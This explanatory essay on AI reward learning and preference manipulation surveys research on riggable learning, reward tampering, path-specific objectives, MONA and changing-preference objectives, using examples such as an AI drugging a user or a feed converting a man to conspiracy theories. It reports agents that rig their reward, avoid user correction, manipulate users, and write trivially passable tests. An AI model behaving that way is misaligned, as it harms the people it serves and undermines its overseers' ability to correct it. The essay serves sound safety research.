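If an AI slips Mara the pizza drug and then obeys every order she gives, it has chosen which orders it will get. The main technical remedy is to design the learning process so that the AI can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AIs that keep learning a reward function while acting on it, and defines two conditions that such learning should meet.

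### Choosing which parent to ask

The main example is a child who decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor". If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a reward function. A learning process that allows the learner to make this choice is called *riggable*.

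Now suppose that asking the mother costs a point, whichever career is right.

| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Score by the answer the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother because that earns 9 points instead of 1. Asking the father would score one point higher under either reward function, banking or medicine, but the child sacrifices that point because the choice of parent also determines which function is used. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI whose learning process isn't riggable never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions its answers stand for can be reassigned so that the sacrifice becomes the best policy.

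They then trained simulated agents on a small grid, taking the mother's answer as the correct one. Reaching a pile of money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracted 0.1. In one version, the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor". The agent could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, but it first went to ask the mother, whose answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. In another version, both parents always said "doctor", and the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it counted the money at half its value, so it took the money for a reward of 4.9 by its own count. Under the correct reward function it scored −0.1, and it could have scored 0.9 by going to the stethoscope.

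### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Write h for everything the AI will have done and seen by the end, and P(R | h) for the probability that the learning process then gives to the reward function R. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives

E(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

For an undecided child, E(h) is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's. The learning process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the AI's expectation of E(h) is the same whatever policy it follows from then on. The AI can still learn a lot, but it can't predict that one course of action will move E(h) in a particular direction.

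The stricter condition is that learning only uncovers facts about the world. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule, P(R | w), that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible world w, such that for every h

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The AI's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they have no effect on the rule.

Both conditions depend on the AI's initial beliefs, so the same example of a child asking a question can fall into any of three classes.

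| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing a parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not in a predictable direction | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |

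The middle case fails the stricter condition because the parents disagree in some worlds. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking after asking her and of medicine after asking him. No rule can make both careers certain in the same world.

An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if it is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. The chance that it ends up with the reward for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

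Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse holds in a weaker sense: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same E(h) after every h. The two processes then have the same best policies, so some uninfluenceable process also makes the chess agent play to lose. An uninfluenceable process depends only on facts about the world, but it can depend on them in a way that makes no sense. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", the constructed process assigns one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

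### Forced heroin meets both conditions

The AI in *Heroin model* treats the person's reward function as a historical fact. Write a for the AI's policy and o for what it goes on to observe. Its expected belief in any reward function R is then

Σ_o P(o | a) × P(R | o, a) = Σ_o P(R, o | a) = P(R | a) = P(R)

The first two steps follow from the rules of probability, and the last holds because R was fixed before the AI acted. So whatever the AI does, its average belief after observing the person equals its starting belief, which makes the process unriggable. The process is also uninfluenceable, because the person's reward function can count as one of the facts that make up the world w.

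The result does not depend on the planner. The planner determines P(o | R, a), how likely each behaviour is under each reward function, and this term drops out when we sum over the observations. So the derivation also holds for an AI that wrongly assumes the person is always rational.

Suppose such an AI gives a 90% probability to plain mild dislike of heroin, and 10% to R(++, −), under which the person strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them. With the scores from the heroin model, forcing is worth

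0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7

and refraining is worth 1, so the AI refrains. It then considers reading a textbook on addiction. Because it assumes rationality, it expects a 10% chance that the book will report craving after forced heroin, which would raise R(++, −) to certainty, and a 90% chance that it won't, which would reduce R(++, −) to zero. The average is 10%, the same as if it never opened the book. But heroin is addictive, so any accurate textbook will report the craving. The AI becomes certain of R(++, −) and forces heroin on someone who mildly dislikes it.

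Someone who knew about heroin could have predicted which way the AI's belief would move, but the AI couldn't, and the definition of unriggable learning refers only to the AI's own expectations. Neither condition restricts the arbitrary scale on which the AI compares the two branches.

The conditions exclude a real kind of failure. Suppose the AI's reward function is defined as whatever the person says they want at the end of the month. An AI that knows all about addiction can then inject the person with heroin, predict that they will ask for more, and count this as the correct answer, much as a child gets the answer it wants by choosing which parent to ask. An uninfluenceable learner that understood addiction would gain nothing from the injection, because it would know that the injection caused the request and that the request therefore carried no information about the correct reward function.

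An AI that assumes the wrong planner can still misread the human. The two arguments from the previous section still apply too. In both, the AI's belief in the twisted reward stays at ε whatever it does, so its learning process trivially meets both conditions, but the AI still gains by changing Mara.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues identify the same weak point in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They consider an agent that treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and learns about it from the user's behaviour. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so the designer has to specify how they relate to that behaviour. The usual choice, noisy rationality, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. They also point out that wanting better information can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the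 user to get it.

### Asking what the person would have said

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an AI to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write that reward function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, the AI gains nothing by writing its own.

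In the grid experiment, the counterfactual agent took its reward function from what it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but got 2.45 under the correct reward function. The counterfactual agent walked the extra distance to the mother and got 5.0.

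In the forced heroin case, this design looks much better than the last one. The AI would learn from how the person would have behaved if left alone, conclude that they mildly dislike heroin, and not inject them. But this works only because the learning process excludes behaviour after an injection, so the designer has to exclude all such behaviour. If the process includes a textbook about other people's addictions and still assumes rationality, the AI will again infer R(++, −), even if it has injected no one.

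The agent also has to be able to estimate the counterfactual. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can do so if the process that produces the reward function is learnable and works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined world. Suppose the AI orders a new soup for Mara and it makes her ill. Without the AI she would never have tried the soup, so the AI may ignore her complaint.

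To prevent rigging, designers also have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Another approach leaves the learning process alone and changes how the AI plans. It comes from work on *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, such as the code, feedback or sensors. In a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use, the designer wants the agent to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then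 gathers them all.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should score all imagined futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the tiles. However, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour has good reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it on the way past, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

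An AI like this would score the pizza drug by its present estimate of what Mara wants. If that estimate favours soup, the AI has no reason to drug her. But if the estimate is already the twisted reward, the AI drugs her anyway, because the design preserves whatever estimate it has. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of alignment methods in general, that they refine or constrain the objective but still treat it as fixed once specified. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a correct estimate of someone's initial preferences does not remove every motive to influence them.

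The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A program on an isolated computer may come close to meeting this assumption, but Mara's preferences don't, because she acts on them herself. Suppose pizza is cheaper for the canteen, and the AI gets 0.6 whenever she orders it, on top of what the meal is worth by her present tastes. Leaving her alone scores 0.5 for the soup. Drugging her scores 0 for the pizza and 0.6 for the saving, so the AI drugs her even though it still correctly judges her lunch by her original tastes.

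*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements the idea of judging changes by present values as a training method. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the system forecasts what it would become with and without learning from that experience. It scores both versions by its current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated environments, including a version of the rocks and diamonds, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

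The method needs initial data that contain no reward hacking, and it depends on accurate value estimates. If the estimated value of every relevant policy is within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε. If the system treats cravings as preferences, ε is large from the start. None of the seven environments contains a person whose preferences can change, so the results don't show how the method would deal with one.

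Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, presents a method for making an AI accept corrections without doing its task any worse. The method lets the AI refuse a correction without penalty, then rewards each action as if the AI had refused, with a small bonus if it accepts. The AI therefore gains nothing by avoiding correction. In a simple grid, it goes straight to its target and accepts requests to shut down. But the original goal still determines which other actions score well. If that goal favours giving Mara the drug, the transformed goal does too, and once she craves pizza, she may see nothing to correct.

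### Removing credit for changes in preferences

The canteen's AI drugged Mara because giving her a taste for pizza led to a saving. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving the AI no credit for effects its actions have on its reward by changing her preferences. They call parts of the world like these preferences *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what one wants for them and that deliberate action can easily harm them.

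Write U(a, z) for the reward that follows if the AI takes action a and the delicate part of the world develops as z. An ordinary AI chooses a to maximise U(a, z_a), where z_a is what a itself leads to. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

U(a, z_d)

where z_d is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action d. For the canteen, d could be leaving Mara alone. The AI then evaluates the drug as if she kept her old tastes and went on ordering soup. That scores 0.5 with no saving, exactly the same as leaving her alone, so there is nothing to gain from the drug.

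Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person would still be there, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, or the agent knocks them in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a canteen AI built this way would not drug Mara to sell her pizza, but it would readily sell her some once she craved it.

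The method requires a good deal of causal knowledge. A designer has to draw a diagram of what affects what, decide which parts are delicate, observe those parts at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed by default. Experiments generally can't measure the effects that the method needs over more than one time step. An experiment would have to show what happens when an action changes Mara's lunch but leaves her tastes as they would have been without the action. Simulations can show this, but only if the simulator models people accurately.

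Even with all of this in place, the AI is only indifferent to what happens to Mara's preferences. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good soup, but the slightly cheaper one uses an additive that leaves her craving pizza. The AI chooses the cheaper soup because the craving doesn't count for or against it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require *stability*, meaning that actions not intended to affect the delicate part of a system are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They have no general way to prove that a system is stable, but they think people's political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already live among many competing influences.

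The researchers' own experiment simulates a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, each of whom becomes more interested in the topics they see. They tried three estimates of how preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Removing the system's incentive to change users helped, but much of the change came from recommendations that served users well by the system's own measure.

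### When side effects look deliberate

Side effects can also have the same result as manipulation. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) discuss a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents. A beginner who loses to an opponent with a flashy, expensive sword blames the sword and buys one, although a plain longsword is just as good. A designer could make the matching system predict purchases as if the match hadn't changed how the player ranks the swords. The system would then predict that the player buys the cheaper longsword whichever sword the opponent carries, so it would have no incentive to choose the misleading match.

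This works if whatever else the player learns from the match is unrelated to the change in their ranking. If the two are correlated, the match can still have an effect through the other things the player learns, even when the ranking is held fixed. Armstrong warns in the discussion that an agent can then learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking. The researchers who devised the original incentive concept agreed that an agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it as a side effect, and they changed their terminology to make this clearer.

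The construction can still prevent some deliberate manipulation. A commenter on the post imagines a site that suggests up to five articles, one after another, to a reader who leaves the first time a suggestion doesn't interest them. The reader follows a link about cats half the time and a first link about pandas 40% of the time, but after reading one panda article they follow every later panda link. Suggesting only panda articles therefore gets 2 clicks on average, while suggesting only cat articles gets about 0.97. If the system plans as if the reader's tastes won't change, it expects only about 0.66 clicks from the pandas and chooses cats. If every available article were equally habit-forming, the reader's tastes would change whatever the system chose.

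A newer method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), does not require singling out preferences in a causal diagram. It trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step. An overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later, without waiting to see how they turn out. The agent therefore gets no credit for making later rewards easier to earn. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while *MONA* led to more useful tests and better code.

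This replaces causal knowledge with the overseer's judgement. If the approval depends on observed outcomes, the agent can again gain from multi-step plans. It can also gain within a single step by misleading the overseer or telling them what they want to hear. And if the overseer reads Mara's craving as a lasting preference and so approves of the drug, the agent will learn to give it to her.

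## When preferences really change: which version of the person counts

An overseer who thinks Mara's craving is a lasting preference might be right. People do come to like new foods, sometimes because somebody kept serving them. The definition of overriding doesn't easily cover this case, because it gives Mara one reward function throughout and lets the AI capture only her behaviour. Carroll and colleagues instead assume that the reward function itself changes and that the AI can help to change it.

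### A reward function that moves

Their model, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has situations and actions like the earlier setting, but adds a set of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything about a person that affects how they judge what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. Each one comes with its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI takes action a in situation s, a transition rule

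T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each next situation s′ together with each next cognitive state θ′. The policies that the model compares are the AI's, not the person's.

Each reward function can score everything, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. Mara has a view today about what an AI should serve her once she craves pizza, and she will also have a view about it when she has the craving. If one policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the designer can use it. Otherwise, the case is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to choose which reward function's scores count.

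### Bob and the conspiracy feed

In the main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a step of inaction at 10 and a step of conspiracy theories at −100, while converted Bob scores inaction at −100 and the theories at 100. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them. Converted Bob wants the AI always to show them, even if he stops believing.

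Bob starts out natural. A designer could score what happens to him by the reward function in force at each step (*real-time reward*), by the one he started with (*initial reward*) or by the one he ends up with (*final reward*). Over H steps, these are

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t), Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t) and Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t)

The table gives the totals for an AI that always shows the theories and for one that never does.

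| Steps | Never shows them (all three standards) | Always shows them, real-time reward | Always shows them, initial reward | Always shows them, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 | 400 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | −500 | 500 |

Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting Bob yields a positive total from the third step on. The total is never positive under initial reward, but it is positive from the first step under final reward, because the whole feed is judged by the preferences Bob has after he has come to like conspiracy theories.

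Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods make this choice implicitly. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period uses roughly real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. A system that learns someone's reward function once and then plans with it uses initial reward. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after a whole conversation is close to using final reward. These matches are approximate and depend on what counts as a step.

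### The twisted reward in another form

One might object that the new model is unnecessary, because a designer could make θ part of the situation and keep a single reward function. For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues show that this works:

R′((s, θ), a) = R_θ(s, a)

R′ is a fixed function that equals natural Bob's reward function when he is natural and converted Bob's when he is converted. It is the twisted reward from earlier, with θ in place of the 0-or-1 mark. Unlike the mark, θ can change back.

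The careful AI in the earlier argument gave the twisted reward only a small probability, ε. Using real-time reward amounts to setting ε to 1. A designer who trains a feed on clicks has in effect assumed that Bob always wanted to be served according to whatever taste the feed gave him. On that assumption, converted Bob has no regret when he reads the theories, so there is no override under the regret definition.

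Real-time reward also has the heroin model's problem with comparing branches. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person scores inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0. After the intervention, they score inaction at 25 and further interventions at 20. Inaction scores 5 higher than intervention under both reward functions, which differ only by a constant of 20. But over five steps, the AI collects 25 by never intervening and 85 by intervening every time except the last. An app that put its users in a generous mood against their wishes would be an example of this.

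A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob's numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, natural Bob should have scored it low enough to outweigh everything converted Bob would enjoy. But then his score would have to depend on how long the feed runs and on what converted Bob reports, and converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, with neither having a reason to stop. This escalation shows that the scores can't serve as honest votes between the two versions of Bob. It doesn't refute someone who thinks that satisfactions at different times add up and accepts that Bob is better off converted.

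### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether an AI influenced Bob depends on how he would have developed without it. The *no-action baseline* is the course his reward function would have taken if the AI had done nothing, or the probabilities of the possible courses if chance plays a part. An AI's policy influences Bob if it leads to a different course or different probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for it influences him. Real-time reward therefore creates an incentive to influence Bob if the AI plans three or more steps ahead, and final reward always does.

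This definition includes side effects. The canteen AI bought the slightly cheaper soup, which contained an additive that made Mara crave pizza. The AI was not rewarded for the craving, but its objective still created an influence incentive under this definition, because every optimal policy involved buying that soup. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental changes to people's preferences can be large, as the simulated article recommender in the previous section showed.

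The baseline is harder to define for a real feed, which has to show people something. Researchers have compared recommender systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison gives a different estimate of influence. The baseline also isn't a standard of what is good for people. A tutor who gives a bored pupil a love of chemistry has influenced the pupil, and that may have been the purpose of the tutoring.

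### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case suggests that an AI that plans further ahead has more to gain from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, in which nothing happens by chance. The person has the first reward function until the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and permanently has the second after that. If the AI can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every best policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

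The reason is that the loss from getting there happens once, while the gain repeats. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, since he reverts when the feed stops, but the same reasoning applies to his numbers. Converting him yields 90 more per step than doing nothing. If natural Bob scored the theories at −10,000 instead of −100, conversion would still yield a higher total once the AI planned 113 steps ahead. A feed that shows a hundred items a day would reach that on the second day.

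A shorter horizon can help, because some kinds of influence take too many steps to carry out and others don't produce a reward in time. It can also do harm, as with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than ordinary news, but leaves the reader disillusioned and less interested in whatever comes next. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 5 for news and 8 for clickbait, while a disillusioned reader gives 1 for news, which restores their trust, and 0 for clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead picks news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 13, while clickbait followed by news totals only 9. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

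Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may reward the system for getting users addicted instead. The best policy may also keep changing as the horizon grows. In one contrived example, influencing the person is best when the horizon is an odd number of steps, and inaction is best when it is even.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans, because one that makes a single choice at a time can still learn to plan for the long term. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, record how long people watch and retrain it on the results, each round improves on the last in the same way as a standard algorithm for long-term planning. With accurate enough predictions and a stable audience, the system ends up with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

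### Serving the person someone used to be

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out natural. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he lost interest by chance, the AI would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning the reward function every month may not help, because the AI will have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, and he will again say he wants the theories.

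Lock-in can also stop people from discovering that they like something. In a simulated kitchen game, a person enjoys delivering plates and doesn't care for delivering onions, but each onion they deliver makes them like delivering onions more. A robot that serves their initial reward function would stop them from picking up the first onion, even when delivering it would improve the team's score. A robot that uses real-time reward would instead block the plates until the person gave in and delivered onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who loves delivering onions has more to enjoy.

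Optimizing for a person's initial reward function can give an AI a reason to change that person, as the example of a reluctant poet, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. By his initial reward function, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he loses 10 at every step by the reward function he then has. Carroll and colleagues point out that this later loss can be made arbitrarily large.

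The AI in this example doesn't aim to change Derek's preferences, but they change because it gives him the life he asked for. The agents in the previous section that judge the future by today's reward function would do the same, even with a perfect estimate of his present wishes. This is less clearly a failure than in Bob's case. Plenty of people would want a friend to push them towards an ambition they knew would be hard. They would probably also want the friend to stop after ten miserable years, but initial reward has no provision for stopping.

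### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The results for Bob assume that he starts out natural and that at least three steps remain.

| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reward function in force at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Permits influence |
| Final reward | The reward function in force at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Permits influence, more than any other |
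| Initial reward | The reward function in force at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Lock-in, and some influence |
| Natural shifts | The reward function he would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Permits influence |
| Constrained real-time | The one in force, but the AI may not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Inaction |
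| Myopic reward | The one in force, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Permits influence |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Influence or lock-in, if the pick is wrong |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Inaction |

Final reward produces an odd result in Derek's case. The AI keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he is ambitious again when he gives the verdict and approves of all the poetry.

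The natural shifts objective resembles the path-specific objectives of the previous section. It avoids some lock-in because it lets people's standards develop as they would have without the AI. It can't use the miserable Derek's reward function to judge his misery, since he would never have become a poet without the AI. Under this objective, the AI also gives up on helping people develop better than they would have on their own.

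ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*: every reward function the person could come to have must rate it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any of those reward functions without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, and so does Taylor now. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

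This rule needs no common scale, because it compares the AI's policy with inaction separately under each reward function. None of the other seven objectives both avoids a common scale and gives every version of the person a say. But a single objection is enough to stop the AI. Natural Bob's veto of the conspiracy theories is a good result, but if a person could come to hate exercise, that version of them vetoes a fitness coach. The more ways a person could turn out, the less the AI may do. If no other policy passes, the AI has to do nothing, even when every version of the person is unhappy with how things are going.

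### What philosophers make of changing selves

Philosophers have mostly asked how people should decide for themselves when their values will change. Carroll and colleagues draw on this work and relate it to their objectives.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to aims they will have later. On this view, natural Bob should refuse the theories and converted Bob should seek them out. An AI that applied this view afresh at each step would leave natural Bob alone and keep giving converted Bob more theories. On the rival *self-interest theory*, people should do what is best for them in the long run. This settles Bob's case only if we already know what makes a life go well. If a life's value is the sum of satisfaction at each moment, Bob should let the AI convert him. Parfit doubted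 that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from a person at a particular moment.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves and acting on the weighted average. In a simple version for Bob, let w be the weight on natural Bob and 1 − w the weight on converted Bob. A step of conspiracy theories is worth

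−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

and a step of inaction is worth

10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

The theories score higher unless natural Bob has more than about 65% of the weight. But if the AI leaves Bob alone, converted Bob never exists, and one might think he shouldn't have a say. Inaction is then worth 10, and it scores higher if natural Bob has more than 45% of the weight. With equal weights, the AI would therefore convert Bob under the first version and leave him alone under the second.

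Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's framework as progress but raise two difficulties. First, someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may keep abandoning their own plans. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weights from the values, since natural Bob's −100 may already include how little he cares about the satisfactions of a future conspiracy theorist. An AI adds a further problem because its own actions determine which future selves exist to be counted.

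L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether Bob could make this calculation. Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they value. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose such a change in the ordinary way, by comparing how good the outcomes will be. On this view, neither of Bob's scores would justify the AI in converting him, because natural Bob's −100 rates something he doesn't yet understand and converted Bob's 100 comes from the values that the feed gave him.

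Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have also suggested a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Converted Bob would approve of what the AI did, so the feed passes. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and suggests requiring that people endorse a nudge both before and after it. The feed fails this stronger test because natural Bob rejects it. Unambiguous desirability extends the same idea to a long series of actions, and it also tends to rule out changes that people would be glad of only later.

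### Holding people to old values

A designer might think the safest AI is one that keeps people as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how this could affect a society in which everyone has a personal assistant.

Each user has values V, and the assistant has a model M of those values, built up from past behaviour. The values that would serve the user best in current conditions are E. Users learn from experience, which moves V towards E at a rate w. The assistant updates M towards V at a rate λ. It also pulls the user towards M with a strength α, because people who rely on an assistant that reflects their past selves tend to stay like them. For one user and assistant, this gives

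dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

If conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up a constant distance behind. Measured in steps, the lag is

(α + λ) / (λw)

In the paper's simulations, λ is normally 0.1 and w is 0.05. With these values, the formula gives the lags in the second column below. The third column uses an extension in which institutions also follow people's values, so E changes more slowly when those values do. The extension assumes that institutions adapt at the same rate as individuals learn.

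| Strength of the assistant's pull, α | User's lag, in steps | Speed of social change, as a share of what outside conditions alone would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues call the slowing of both people and institutions *double stagnation*. In their simulations, users with a weak pull recovered quickly after a sudden change in conditions, while those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted.

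Users would find this hard to notice, because the distance between their values and the assistant's estimate of them is 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong the pull is. The assistant therefore seems to understand its user equally well whether both are 20 steps behind or 120. In the model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their values. This assistant only holds its users still, but that counts as influence under the no-action baseline.

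The lag is unsurprising, because the model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, and it uses no data from real users. The mathematics does show how quickly the damage grows, and that updating the assistant's model faster reduces it. The researchers propose an assistant that pulls less and learns faster when its user is badly adapted to current conditions. A real assistant would have to estimate this from indirect signs.

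The remedy also assumes that people should move toward E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and that holding on to old values might protect people while a society abandons human rights. If everyone around Bob became a conspiracy theorist and life was easier for believers, his scepticism would count as lag in the model, and the adaptive assistant would weaken it.

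### Overridden or changed

We can describe Bob in two ways after a week of conspiracy theories. In one, his reward function is still the natural one and the feed has captured his behaviour. He loses 110 at each step, 100 from the theories and the 10 he would have had in peace. In the other, his reward function has changed and he loses nothing. He would keep clicking in either case, so his behaviour can't show us which description is right.

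The structure of the case doesn't settle which version of the person counts either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to work out. Tired Diana gives inaction a reward of 10 and the nudge −100. Once she has exercised, energised Diana gives inaction −100 and the nudge 100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. If the trainer stops, she becomes tired again. The rewards and transitions are all the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would say that the feed has captured Bob and that the trainer has helped Diana become more herself. If both judgments are correct, no objective based only on the rewards and transitions can reproduce them both.

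Neither Bob's recovery as soon as the feed stops nor his earlier self's objection shows that he was overridden, because both are equally true of Diana. Later approval doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana either, since both approve.

Sometimes what looks like a change of preference is a change of belief. Bob may always have wanted to know the truth, and the feed may only have persuaded him that the conspiracy theories are true. His reward function would then be unchanged, but he would be serving it badly because of false beliefs, which fits the original definition of overriding. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't generally count as a change of reward function. They suggest that a designer could score events by what the person would think of them with correct beliefs. But current reward learning methods don't separate beliefs from preferences, and someone has to decide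 which beliefs are correct. This approach also doesn't help with Derek, who may understand his situation perfectly well both before and after he becomes a poet.

The difference between Bob and Diana has to come from facts that the numbers leave out, such as whether the feed lied, whether Diana hired the trainer, and whether either of them could have refused. A richer model could include how each change came about, as well as people's *meta-preferences*, which are their preferences about which preferences to have or how those may change. Natural Bob might accept having his mind changed by a good argument but not by a feed. The economist David George argued that second-order preferences of this kind can settle whether a change was good for someone, as long as they don't change along with the first-order ones. A feed that taught Bob to approve of how it had converted him would change both.

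## Telling legitimate change from overriding

Bob's feed and Diana's trainer have the same rewards and transitions, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how the change happened. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of legitimacy, and four cases show where the tests give different results.

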